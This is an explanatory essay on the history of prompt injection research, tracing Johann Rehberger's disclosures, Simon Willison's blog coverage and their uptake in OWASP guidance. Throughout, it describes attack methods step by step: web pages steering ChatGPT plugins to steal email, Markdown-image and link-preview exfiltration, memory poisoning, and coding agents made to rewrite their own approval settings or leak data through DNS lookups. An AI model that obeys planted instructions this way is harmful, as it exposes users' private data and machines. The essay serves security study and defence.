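# Johann Rehberger's influence on prompt injection research, and Simon Willison's part in spreading it

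## Rehberger, Willison and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a model that is trained on text and follows instructions in ordinary language. An attacker gets untrusted text mixed in with the application's trusted instructions, and that text changes what the model does. The attack got its name in September 2022 and still has no complete fix.

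Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who looks for prompt injection vulnerabilities in commercial AI products. He reports them privately to the vendor and publishes them later, a practice called responsible disclosure. He blogs at Embrace The Red as wunderwuzzi. He came to AI from conventional security work. His *Speaker Profile* from a congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, says that he set up red teams at Microsoft and Uber and directed one at Electronic Arts. Red teams attack their own employer's systems to find the holes before real attackers do.

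Simon Willison is a software developer and blogger who has covered Rehberger's findings since May 2023. According to his *About me* page, he started the blog in 2002, helped create the web framework Django, and works on the open source data tool Datasette. He coined the term "prompt injection" and later "the lethal trifecta", which describes an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

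People explaining prompt injection often mention Rehberger's disclosures, which reached them partly through Willison's blog. Judging how influential the disclosures have been requires some understanding of the attack and of who discovered which part of it.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is possible because these applications combine the developer's instructions and the user's input into one piece of text. A translation tool, for example, may have a fixed instruction to translate what follows into French, and the program appends whatever the user typed. If the user's text contains its own instruction, the model may follow that instead of translating.

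In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of the input as code. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database never runs the input. Willison hoped for a similar fix for LLMs, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture.

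In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in December 2025 that an LLM does not separate commands from data as a database does. It takes in all text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one.

Vendors try to add the missing boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that label its role, such as user or tool output, and training models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those tags determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages in different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation about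 gardening, the probes scored text in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as coming from the user.

The style of the text outweighed the label. The gardening conversation comes from one open model, but the researchers found a similar pattern in others, and the effect tracks the success of real attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers eliminated SQL injection, and advises developers to use ordinary, non-LLM safeguards to limit what the system can do once an attack gets through.

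### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile text, and indirect when somebody else plants it in content that the LLM reads for the user, such as a web page, an email or a document. David C's example is a job applicant who, without accessing the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

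Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules. People often call this prompt injection too, but Willison (2024) objected in a March post. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes.

Rehberger distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection slightly differently than Willison does. Embrace The Red's *AI Injections*, from early 2023, treats direct injection as a form of jailbreak, while noting that most jailbreaks involve no injection. *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2023), a talk from that December, sorts threats by attacker: the user in a jailbreak or direct injection, a third party in an indirect one. He and Willison would therefore classify the French translation trick differently. They agree about indirect injection,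 which most of Rehberger's published attacks use and which is the case that matters here.

People still use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how an exchange on X with Willison and others changed its author's mind, but Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, admitted that many people guess the term's meaning from its words.

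### The May 2023 plugin demonstration

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT could use plugins, add-ons that connected it to other services. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* recounts how Rehberger noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT use the Expedia plugin to start a flight search the user hadn't requested. An unwanted flight search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with access to private data and found Zapier, which could read a user's email once the user had granted permission.

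The attacker puts instructions on a web page. The victim asks ChatGPT to read the page, and a browsing plugin fetches it. ChatGPT follows the instructions and has the Zapier plugin retrieve the victim's latest email. ChatGPT then summarizes the email, adds the summary to a web address that the attacker controls, and has the browsing plugin open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker's server.

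ChatGPT was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. The attacker had no access to the mailbox but could use ChatGPT's.

In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison (2023) wrote on 19 May that this was "the first working proof of concept I've seen" of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger made the stronger claim that it was the first end-to-end case in which indirect injection exploited a confused deputy to take personal data. Willison's wording is safer, since neither man could know everything others had tried. The attack worked only on users who had enabled both plugins. Zapier soon blocked the attack on its side by requiring an authenticated confirmation from the user, which ChatGPT could not supply by following a link in the chat.

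### Markdown image exfiltration

Exfiltration means sending private data out of a system to an attacker. The plugin attack did this with a tool that could open web addresses. A more common method needs only a chat window that displays images.

Chatbots usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that the application turns into headings, links and images. Markdown specifies an image by its web address, which the user's browser contacts automatically to load the picture. Injected instructions can therefore make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains a summary of the conversation, which the attacker can read in the server's log. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the technique against Microsoft's chatbot, where a comment or an advertisement on a web page was enough to steal other data from the same page.

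The usual fix is to restrict where images may load from. Rehberger reported the Bing flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. As far as he could tell from the outside, the fix relied at least partly on a Content Security Policy, a list of permitted sources that the browser enforces, which let Bing Chat load images from only a few trusted domains. This kind of fix blocks one way of sending data out but does not prevent the injection itself. It also depends on the list being strict. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the list allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would redirect a request to another server.

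OpenAI took longer to act. Rehberger wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins* that he had reported the problem on 9 April 2023, and that the company called image rendering a feature and planned no change. From December, ChatGPT's web app checked with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* called this a step in the right direction but listed gaps. Data could still leak one character at a time (nine of the 36 letters and digits passed in a quick test), and the iPhone app had no check.

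The leak has recurred. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a 2025 bypass that exposed past conversations. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported Permiso Security's finding that ChatGPT still automatically loaded images from pages it had summarized.

### Who found what

Rehberger acknowledges in his own writing that he discovered neither prompt injection nor its indirect form, and that somebody else found the ChatGPT image leak shortly before he did. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) credits the original discovery to Preamble, a company that reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection" and disclosed it publicly later that year. Riley Goodside drew attention to the problem with a set of examples in September 2022, and Willison named it the next day. Willison also told the 2025 meetup, "I did not discover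 the vulnerability," explaining that he had seen a class of attack without a name and had a blog where he could name it.

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in early 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text, that text can work like program code. They classified the resulting threats, from data theft and fraud to self-spreading malware, and tried attacks on Bing Chat and on their own test applications. The paper also discusses assistants that read and send email. Rehberger's plugin demonstration showed that kind of danger in a product the public was using, where text on a web page could cause a user's email to be read and sent elsewhere.

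Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, credited the image leak to Roman Samoilenko on 14 April. Samoilenko's version relied on a user copying text from a hostile site and pasting it into ChatGPT. Rehberger says that Samoilenko found the flaw at the end of March and that he found it independently a few days later. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* also describes the discoveries as independent. The date of Rehberger's report to OpenAI is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it. He clearly added the plugin route, in which the hostile text comes from a web page and the user doesn't have to paste anything.

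### The range of *Trust No AI*

Rehberger's distinctive contribution was to keep demonstrating known weaknesses in products companies had already shipped. *Trust No AI*, his December 2024 paper, groups the results under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the standard triad of information security.

Eight of the paper's sixteen scenarios concern confidentiality, including the image leak and the Zapier attack. Rehberger names eleven products in which he had found and reported the image leak, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard, Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat. In another scenario, a web page could use a ChatGPT plugin called Chat with Code to make a user's private code repositories public, and OpenAI removed the plugin. The attacks grew more serious as the products gained capabilities. In 2024 Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it leak every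 later conversation. He also used instructions on a web page to get Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that operates a desktop computer, to download and run malware.

The five integrity scenarios are about output that misleads the user or causes problems in other software. Hidden text in a Google Docs file could turn the AI summary into a scam message with a phone number to call. Rehberger reported this in June 2023, and Google had not resolved it when the paper came out. An email could carry instructions that took effect only when a particular person used Microsoft 365 Copilot to read it. The three availability scenarios are the thinnest part. Rehberger tried to trap ChatGPT in an endless loop, but OpenAI had already set a limit of ten calls. He did get Copilot to refuse to summarize an email, and he got ChatGPT to store a false memory that made it refuse to answer anything further.

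Rehberger's catalogue consists mostly of his own successes. It gives no success rates and doesn't count the products that resisted his attacks. Some entries build on other people's discoveries, such as Goodside's finding that LLMs read characters invisible to users. The catalogue is still good evidence that the same few mistakes recurred in products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Evidence that anyone learned about prompt injection from these cases has to come from other people's writing.

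### When an example becomes canonical

An example is canonical when other people use it to explain the whole class of attack, not just to report a bug in one product. Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* uses one of Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstrations this way, to introduce general readers to indirect prompt injection. In an earlier case, Joseph Thacker (2023) explained the plugin attack step by step on the day Willison posted about it. Rehberger had not yet released the text of the attack, so Thacker wrote a simplified stand-in. But Thacker also worked with Rehberger on Google Bard that year, so his post is weaker evidence that the example reached beyond a small circle of researchers.

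David C's post shows that a researcher can influence an explanation without his work being used as the standard example. The post ends with thanks to Rehberger for discussions, so he evidently had some part in it, but its main example is an imaginary job applicant.

One can look for reuse of Rehberger's examples in Willison's posts, press reports, and reference works such as the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) list of LLM risks. A mention shows that the writer knew of the work, but whether an example had come to represent a whole class of flaws has to be judged from how the writer uses it. A vendor's patch doesn't help with that judgment, because it shows only that the vendor thought the flaw was worth fixing.

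## Willison's coverage and the lethal trifecta

By the end of August 2026, Willison had tagged 19 blog posts with Rehberger's name: two from 2023, ten from 2024, six from 2025 and one from 2026. That was equal to about 12% of the 162 posts he had tagged "prompt-injection". The only new prompt injection post in his archive by late November was about OpenAI models that wrote strange instructions into their own working summaries. His tag index still listed 19 posts for Rehberger then, compared with 12 for Nicholas Carlini, another well-known security researcher, and eight for Riley Goodside.

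Willison doesn't apply the tag consistently. At least three posts discuss Rehberger's findings, under the titles of Rehberger's own blog posts, without the tag or his name. They cover a leak in Google Bard in November 2023 (Willison, 2023), OpenAI's partial fix for image leaks that December, and a flaw in Amazon Q in January 2024 (Willison, 2024). Including them brings the total to at least 22. However, one of the 19 tagged posts is mostly about an attack that the security company PromptArmor found in Google's Antigravity coding tool, and it mentions Rehberger's related report only in an update.

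Counting posts also gives a one-line quotation the same weight as a long review. One of the six posts from 2025 summarizes 15 separate reports, so the drop from ten posts doesn't necessarily mean less coverage.

### What Willison adds

Most of these posts are a paragraph or two long. Willison typically restates the finding in plain words, compares it with earlier cases and draws a general rule.

In June 2024, Willison wrote about Rehberger's finding that text in a code file could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, leak data through a Markdown image. He introduced it as "yet another example" of a familiar vulnerability and listed five products that had had it before. He wrote that any chat interface has this vulnerability if it has access to both private and untrusted data and can display Markdown images. This rule gave developers of other products a way to check their own.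 He also mentioned a new tag he was using to track such cases.

Willison's summaries also leave out details. In April 2024 he covered Rehberger's attack on NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about a user's uploaded documents. He explained that a planted document could leak the contents of the others, and advised developers to avoid displaying images or even outbound links. He left out a more specific point from Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, that an attacker who controls only one entry in a shared spreadsheet or database, such as a name in a profile, might still reach other people's data. Rehberger later corrected the product's name in his post and thanked Willison for noticing the mistake, so the two were evidently reading each other. Google fixed the flaw two days after Willison's post, but Rehberger had reported it privately the previous December and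 had already published it himself, so the timing is weak evidence that Willison's post prompted the fix.

Rehberger sometimes taught Willison something new. Chat services such as Slack and Discord automatically fetch any link posted in a conversation to show a preview. In August 2024 Rehberger pointed out that a chatbot could therefore leak data by posting a link, even if nobody clicked on it. Willison wrote that this was a vulnerability he "hadn't thought about before" and passed on Rehberger's advice that apps can turn the previews off. This is better evidence of influence than the tag count, because Willison says his understanding changed.

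### The lethal trifecta

Willison developed his best-known general rule partly in his comments on Rehberger's findings. In his Bard post of November 2023, he called such attacks "inevitable" wherever a system combines private data with untrusted input. In his Copilot Chat post of 16 June 2024, he added a third condition, a way for the data to get out. Exactly a year later, Willison (2025) named the combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

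The trifecta consists of three capabilities:

- access to private data, such as a user's email or files;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give the instruction; without private data, there is nothing worth taking; and without external communication, the agent cannot send the data out. Willison therefore told the 2025 meetup that removing any one of the three is enough to prevent the attack.

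Willison considers external communication the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, since an assistant that can't read the user's data or anything from outside isn't much use. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests, but it doesn't prevent the injection itself. Willison liked it because fixed rules enforce the limit, rather than another AI model that an attacker could also fool.

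Blocking every way to send data out is still hard. A month later Willison described how Ayush Paul had got past a similar restriction in Claude. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that came from a search, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site on which the sequence of links Claude followed spelled out the user's details. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow links from fetched pages.

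The June 2025 post is mainly a warning to users, because vendors can fix their own products but can't control what people connect to them. Willison worried particularly about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets people plug tools from different sources into one agent. Each tool may be harmless alone, but the user may not notice that together they complete the trifecta. He also distrusted "guardrail" products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

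The rule covers only data theft. Willison told the meetup that an agent that can do damage without leaking anything presents "a whole other set of problems", and that exposure to malicious instructions could then be enough on its own to cause trouble.

Willison described coining and boosting terms as a hobby and called himself "a total opportunist" about it. Unlike "prompt injection", "lethal trifecta" has no obvious meaning, and he hoped people who heard it would look up what the three things were. The term spread partly because the name is good and his blog is widely read, so not every use of it is a sign of Rehberger's influence.

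A three-part rule could also have come from work other than Rehberger's. Ten months before the trifecta post, Michael Bargury told the Black Hat security conference in *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) that an attacker needs a way in, a jailbreak to take control, and a way out or a way "to impact". His slides quote Willison on another point, so the borrowing in this small field goes in several directions. Bargury lists the stages of an attack, while Willison lists features of the product that a developer can check before anybody attacks.

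### Who found the examples

To show that the problem is common, Willison listed 17 affected products. Three cases came from the preceding few weeks, and the other 14 went back as far as April 2023. Willison named the products in the post but not the people who found the flaws. Each product name links to one of his earlier posts, as his feed confirms, so readers can trace the finders.

| Product | Date of Willison's post | Who found the flaw |
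|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | April 2023 | Roman Samoilenko; Rehberger independently |
| ChatGPT plugins | May 2023 | Rehberger |
| Google Bard | November 2023 | Rehberger, with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake |
| Writer.com | December 2023 | Kai Greshake and PromptArmor |
| Amazon Q for Business | January 2024 | Rehberger |
| Google NotebookLM | April 2024 | Rehberger |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | June 2024 | Rehberger |
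| Google AI Studio | August 2024 | Rehberger |
| Microsoft Copilot | August 2024 | Michael Bargury |
| Slack | August 2024 | PromptArmor |
| Mistral Le Chat | October 2024 | Academics at UC San Diego and Nanyang Technological University |
| xAI's Grok | December 2024 | Rehberger |
| Claude iOS app | December 2024 | Rehberger |
| ChatGPT Operator | February 2025 | Rehberger |
| GitLab Duo | May 2025 | Legit Security |
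| GitHub's MCP server | May 2025 | Invariant Labs |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Aim Labs |

Rehberger found nine of the 17 cases, alone or with others, but none of the three recent ones. This count excludes the ChatGPT image leak, which he also discovered independently, because Willison links to Samoilenko's version.

Willison's tag identifies only seven of the nine. The eighth is Bard, which could read a user's Google documents and email. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that Google let Bard load images only from permitted domains, several of them Google's own. Rehberger found that anyone could use a Google scripting service to collect data on one of those domains. He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. He thanked Thacker and Greshake for collaborating. Singh, writing for the bug bounty company HackerOne, credits all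 three.

The ninth is Amazon Q for Business, a workplace chatbot. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*, a planted file could make the chatbot display a link, disguised as a sign-in prompt, that contained a summary of the conversation. Amazon had a fix running worldwide 25 days after Rehberger reported the problem.

The Microsoft Copilot case on the list comes from Bargury's conference talk, and Willison (2024) linked to material from that talk on 14 August. It is easy to confuse with a separate Copilot attack that Rehberger published ten days later, which Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* (2024) describes.

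Nine of 14 is a large share for one researcher, but the list is of attacks that Willison had already blogged about, and he was following Rehberger's blog closely. The proportions might look different if he had followed PromptArmor's as closely from the start. The list is also weighted toward Rehberger's specialty in those years, getting data out of chatbots through images and links. It omits Rehberger's October 2024 demonstration against Claude Computer Use, which Willison had covered, presumably because that attack installed malware and didn't itself steal data. The nine cases are therefore good evidence that Rehberger supplied much of the material from which Willison generalized, but they can't establish his share of all prompt injection research at the time.

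Rehberger also got little visible credit for them. His name doesn't appear in the list itself, and the posts linked for Bard and Amazon Q don't mention him either.

Since June 2025, people other than Rehberger have supplied most of the new examples. By late November 2026, Willison had 30 posts under "lethal-trifecta". He has written five posts under Rehberger's tag since coining the term, and only two of them also have the trifecta tag. One of those two is the Antigravity post, which covers PromptArmor's attack. Other posts under the trifecta tag cover a leak that Abi Raghuram found in the note-taking product Notion and one that Noma Security found in Salesforce's agents.

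### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published one vulnerability report a day under the title Month of AI Bugs. Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) summarized the first 15 reports in *The Summer of Johann*, giving each one a sentence. He called the series a "fantastic and horrifying" demonstration of how widespread these flaws still were, almost three years after the first discussions of prompt injection.

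The 15 reports covered ten products, most of them coding agents, which write and run software with varying degrees of supervision. Devin and Google's Jules had three reports each, and OpenHands, an open source agent, had two. ChatGPT, OpenAI's Codex, an Anthropic tool for file access, Cursor, Amp, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot had one each.

Willison identified several patterns in the attacks. Every attack began when the system read untrusted content, such as a web page, a bug report or an automated message. Many then leaked data, often through the old image technique. Lists of permitted domains failed repeatedly because they were too broad. ChatGPT and Codex both trusted Microsoft cloud domains on which anybody can rent space, so an attacker could collect data at an approved address. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running most commands but exempted a few that look up internet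 addresses, and an attacker could hide data in the address being looked up.

Coding agents added dangers that earlier chatbots didn't have. They run commands, so a successful injection can run commands too. Some could also edit their own settings. In Amp and GitHub Copilot, injected text could make the agent rewrite a configuration file so that it could act without the user's approval, which had been the main safeguard.

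Not all of this was new. The attack that installed malware through OpenHands was the one Rehberger had used against Claude Computer Use ten months earlier. The flaw in Anthropic's file tool was an ordinary programming mistake in how it checked folder names, and another researcher, Elad Beber, had reported it independently. The repetition matters more than novelty because it shows that Rehberger could work through one product after another with a few known methods and still publish daily.

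Many of the flaws were still open. Rehberger had given vendors 90 or 120 days before publishing, and Willison wrote that "an alarming number" hadn't issued a fix by then, though he gave no figure. His impression was that vendors mostly left a flaw open when fixing it would have made the tool much less useful, and he concluded that some of these products were "insecure as designed". That explanation seems plausible for an agent marketed on running commands unsupervised. It is less convincing for the image leaks, because other vendors had been fixing those since 2023 without making their products much less useful.

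Willison's article also condensed the series' fifteen technical write-ups into one page with a short list of recurring mistakes, so a developer could learn from it without reading any of the originals.

### The AI Kill Chain

Rehberger also drew on Willison's ideas. On 9 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta", Rehberger published *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, which Willison's feed links to. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* later credited Willison with coining "this excellent term" and used it to explain another Microsoft Copilot attack.

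Rehberger also coined the term "AI Kill Chain" for a three-step attack in which a prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, and the agent then uses a tool automatically. Willison wrote that his own description of the lethal trifecta had inspired it. He was describing someone else's thinking and had an interest in the claim, but it is believable because Rehberger had quickly adopted the term "lethal trifecta".

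The word "automatically" matters because many agents try to contain prompt injection by asking the user to confirm each action, which would break the chain at its last step. The attacks on Amp and GitHub Copilot show how that protection can fail. Vendors had begun to stop agents from editing their own settings, but in September 2025 Rehberger described a variant in which two different agents on the same computer could still edit each other's.

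The difference between the two ideas is clearest in an attack that runs code without stealing anything. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, another report from the August series, covers Amazon's coding assistant, not the workplace chatbot. Rehberger put instructions in a source code comment. When the assistant read the file, it ran a command that opened the calculator on the developer's computer, a traditional, harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run any program. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that the assistant could run certain commands without asking the user.

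The trifecta doesn't describe this attack well, because the attack involved untrusted content but neither read private data nor sent anything out. Blocking outgoing traffic wouldn't have prevented it, and a real attacker could have deleted the developer's files instead of opening a calculator. The Kill Chain fits at every step: the comment was the injection, the assistant used the developer's permissions on the attacker's behalf, and the command ran without approval.

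The workplace chatbot attack, by contrast, had the whole trifecta but lacked the last step of the Kill Chain. The attacker wanted the conversation, and the chatbot combined private data, a planted file and a link that could carry the data out. But the victim had to click the link, and the chatbot didn't use any tool automatically.

Many attacks fit both descriptions. An attacker who can run programs on a computer that holds private files and has an internet connection can usually steal the files with little extra work. The malware in the Claude Computer Use demonstration connected the machine to a server from which an attacker could send it commands.

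## Citations in OWASP guidance, vulnerability records and research papers

OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance for developers. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications explains each risk, suggests defenses, gives example attacks and ends with references. OWASP released version 1.1 on 16 October 2023, and eight of its 77 references lead to Embrace The Red (OWASP, 2023).

| Risk in version 1.1 | References | To Embrace The Red | Subjects of the posts |
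|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 3 | Plugin attack on email; Chat with Code; *AI Injections* |
| Insecure Output Handling | 6 | 2 | Plugin attack on email; not trusting LLM responses |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 9 | 2 | Plugin attack on email; Chat with Code |
| Excessive Agency | 4 | 1 | Plugin attack on email |
| The other six risks | 46 | 0 | None |

The eight references lead to four posts, and four of the references go to Rehberger's account of the May 2023 plugin attack. OWASP's contributors used that attack as a standard example of four different risks: hostile text reached the model, nobody checked the model's output before it left the system, one plugin acted on a request that came from another plugin's web page, and ChatGPT could read email and open web addresses without asking. Under Excessive Agency, which means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or autonomy than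 it needs, they replaced the post's title with "Confused Deputy Problem", the name of the general problem.

Kai Greshake wrote or co-wrote three of the 12 references under Prompt Injection, the same number as Rehberger.

### OWASP's example attacks

OWASP doesn't credit any researcher for its example attacks, so any link to Rehberger has to be inferred from their details. The closest match is under Insecure Plugin Design, where injected text makes a code management plugin transfer a user's repositories to someone else and lock the user out. The same entry cites Rehberger's Chat with Code post. The post describes a different harm, but a code management plugin is an unusual enough choice that the post probably suggested the example.

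OWASP's Prompt Injection entry includes an example in which a web page makes the model display an image whose address contains a summary of the conversation. This example was not yet in version 0.9, the release candidate that OWASP (2023) prepared in July. It could have come from Rehberger or from Roman Samoilenko, whose post on the image leak OWASP also cites. In the example, the hostile text comes from a web page, as in Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat, whereas Samoilenko's victim had to paste it in. But OWASP doesn't cite the Bing Chat post, and Greshake's team had tried attacks on Bing Chat too.

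In another example from version 0.9, a web page makes the model delete the user's emails. Version 1.1 added that the model uses a plugin to do this. That brought the example closer to Rehberger's demonstration, although his attack copied an email and deleted nothing. The example of a job applicant's CV that gets a recruiter's model to recommend the applicant almost certainly comes from Greshake, who wrote a post about that trick.

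### Rehberger as a contributor

Version 1.1 lists Rehberger among its core team members and contributors. OWASP was therefore citing one of its own contributors, which makes the eight references weaker evidence of outside recognition. The list doesn't show what he worked on, so he may or may not have proposed the references himself. Kudelski Security and AI Village, a hacker community, also have people on the list and posts among the references. Greshake, Samoilenko and Willison aren't on the list, so the references to their work are better evidence of outside recognition.

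It would still have been hard for Rehberger to fill the OWASP document with his own posts. OWASP describes a team of nearly 500 people, more than 125 of them active, who wrote up 43 threats and voted to choose ten. Separate sub-teams then reviewed each entry, including its references, and opened it to public comment. The document cites the plugin post four times under three different labels, which suggests that different people added the citations, though one person could have recommended the post to all of them.

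His contribution is also a kind of influence in its own right, because he helped to produce the guidance directly.

Willison's coverage probably had little to do with OWASP's decision to cite Rehberger. The three Embrace The Red references under Prompt Injection were already in version 0.9, whose entries date from 1 July 2023. By then Willison had published one post under Rehberger's tag, about the plugin attack, and it didn't cover *AI Injections* or Chat with Code, both of which OWASP cited. An OWASP contributor could have found Embrace The Red through Willison and read further. Some contributors knew Willison's blog, because version 1.1 also cites his Dual LLM pattern, a design in which the model that can use tools never reads untrusted text directly. But if Rehberger was already taking part in the OWASP project in July, OWASP didn't need Willison to find Rehberger's work.

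### Later editions

OWASP (2024) published the 2025 edition on 18 November 2024. Under Prompt Injection, it kept the references to the plugin attack and Chat with Code but dropped *AI Injections*. This isn't strong evidence that anyone reconsidered the two it kept, because the contributors carried over nine of the 12 old references, including one about a plugin that OpenAI had removed.

Apart from a second listing of Greshake's paper, the contributors added four references to that entry, all research papers or government publications. They didn't add Rehberger's 2024 attacks on ChatGPT's memory or Claude Computer Use. The reference list was shifting toward formal research, and the Rehberger work it cited still dated from 2023.

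OWASP didn't adopt either man's terminology. Version 1.1 treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. The 2025 edition calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. This reverses the relationship in Rehberger's *AI Injections* and leaves out the distinction Willison had been trying to establish. The 2025 edition also dropped "confused deputy" from its definition of indirect injection.

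OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. In September, OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, so a case that OWASP uses can reach many developers who have never read Embrace The Red.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an overview by a security company, the Prompt Injection entry now covers instructions that persist in a model's memory. Another entry covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's answer, which is how the image leak works. OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 for systems that use tools and carry memory between sessions, gives memory and context poisoning its own entry. Rehberger had demonstrated attacks of all these kinds, but other researchers had worked on them too, so the overlap doesn't establish that OWASP took the ideas from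 him or that the newer documents cite him.

Companies that explain OWASP's list to their customers also reuse Rehberger's cases, sometimes loosely. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* cites his GitHub Copilot Chat attack while warning about backdoors that someone might plant in a coding assistant's training data. His attack leaked data through an image and didn't need a backdoor.

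### Vulnerability and incident records

A CVE entry gives a software flaw a public identifier, so that people fixing or tracking it can refer to the same thing. The flaws Rehberger reported in the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot in August 2025 both have one. An identifier is good evidence that the people responsible for vulnerability records took a flaw seriously, but weak evidence of influence, because obscure flaws get the same kind of identifier as famous ones.

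A missing entry is harder to interpret, because a working attack on a popular product can leave little trace in formal records. Willison noted in December 2024 that xAI had closed all of Rehberger's reports about its Grok chatbot as "Informational". Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in its Antigravity coding tool, and wouldn't pay rewards for reporting them.

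The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors news reports of harm from AI. Its entry *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* names Rehberger in connection with an attack that planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory. The OECD classifies the attack as a hazard rather than an incident, because it took place in controlled research and the harm was only potential. Most of Rehberger's published attacks would fall into the same category, since he tests the attacks on himself and reports what he finds.

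The entry is weak evidence of recognition, because an AI system wrote both the summary and the reason for the classification, and the OECD warns against treating the monitor's content as its official view. The entry shows that press coverage of the attack reached the monitor, but not that an expert there judged the attack important.

### Expert opinion and incident counts

There are many hazards but few incidents, so one objection is that Rehberger and others may have persuaded security experts to worry about an attack that seldom does much harm.

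For the 2026 edition, OWASP's contributors checked practitioners' votes against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that votes made up three-quarters of the final score and incidents one-quarter. Prompt injection ranked first because practitioners voted it the top risk; on incidents alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten.

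OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates the risk because companies are already spending money to prevent attacks.

That may be true of some companies, but the count can't confirm it, because you would expect a low number both if defenses work and if attackers rarely try. Figures on blocked attempts could help to separate these explanations, as could comparing well-defended companies with poorly defended ones. Invicti nevertheless tells its readers that low counts mean "the defenses are working".

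OWASP interpreted the opposite gap differently. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident count, and OWASP concluded that practitioners had underestimated the risk. Both interpretations may be right, since a model can be wrong without any attacker for a security team to stop. But OWASP needs independent evidence for an explanation it applies only where the data contradict the experts' first choice.

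Rehberger's results make it hard to accept the defense effect as the whole explanation. The number of unfixed flaws in his August 2025 series suggests that the industry is not successfully defending against prompt injection.

The way people record incidents could account for part of the gap. The databases list vulnerabilities, so an entry may describe a researcher's finding that never had a victim, while a flaw the vendor declines to recognize may not appear. The categories also overlap. OWASP's contributors cited the plugin attack under four risks in 2023. Someone filing it under only one could reasonably choose any of the four, and three of those choices would leave it out of the prompt injection count.

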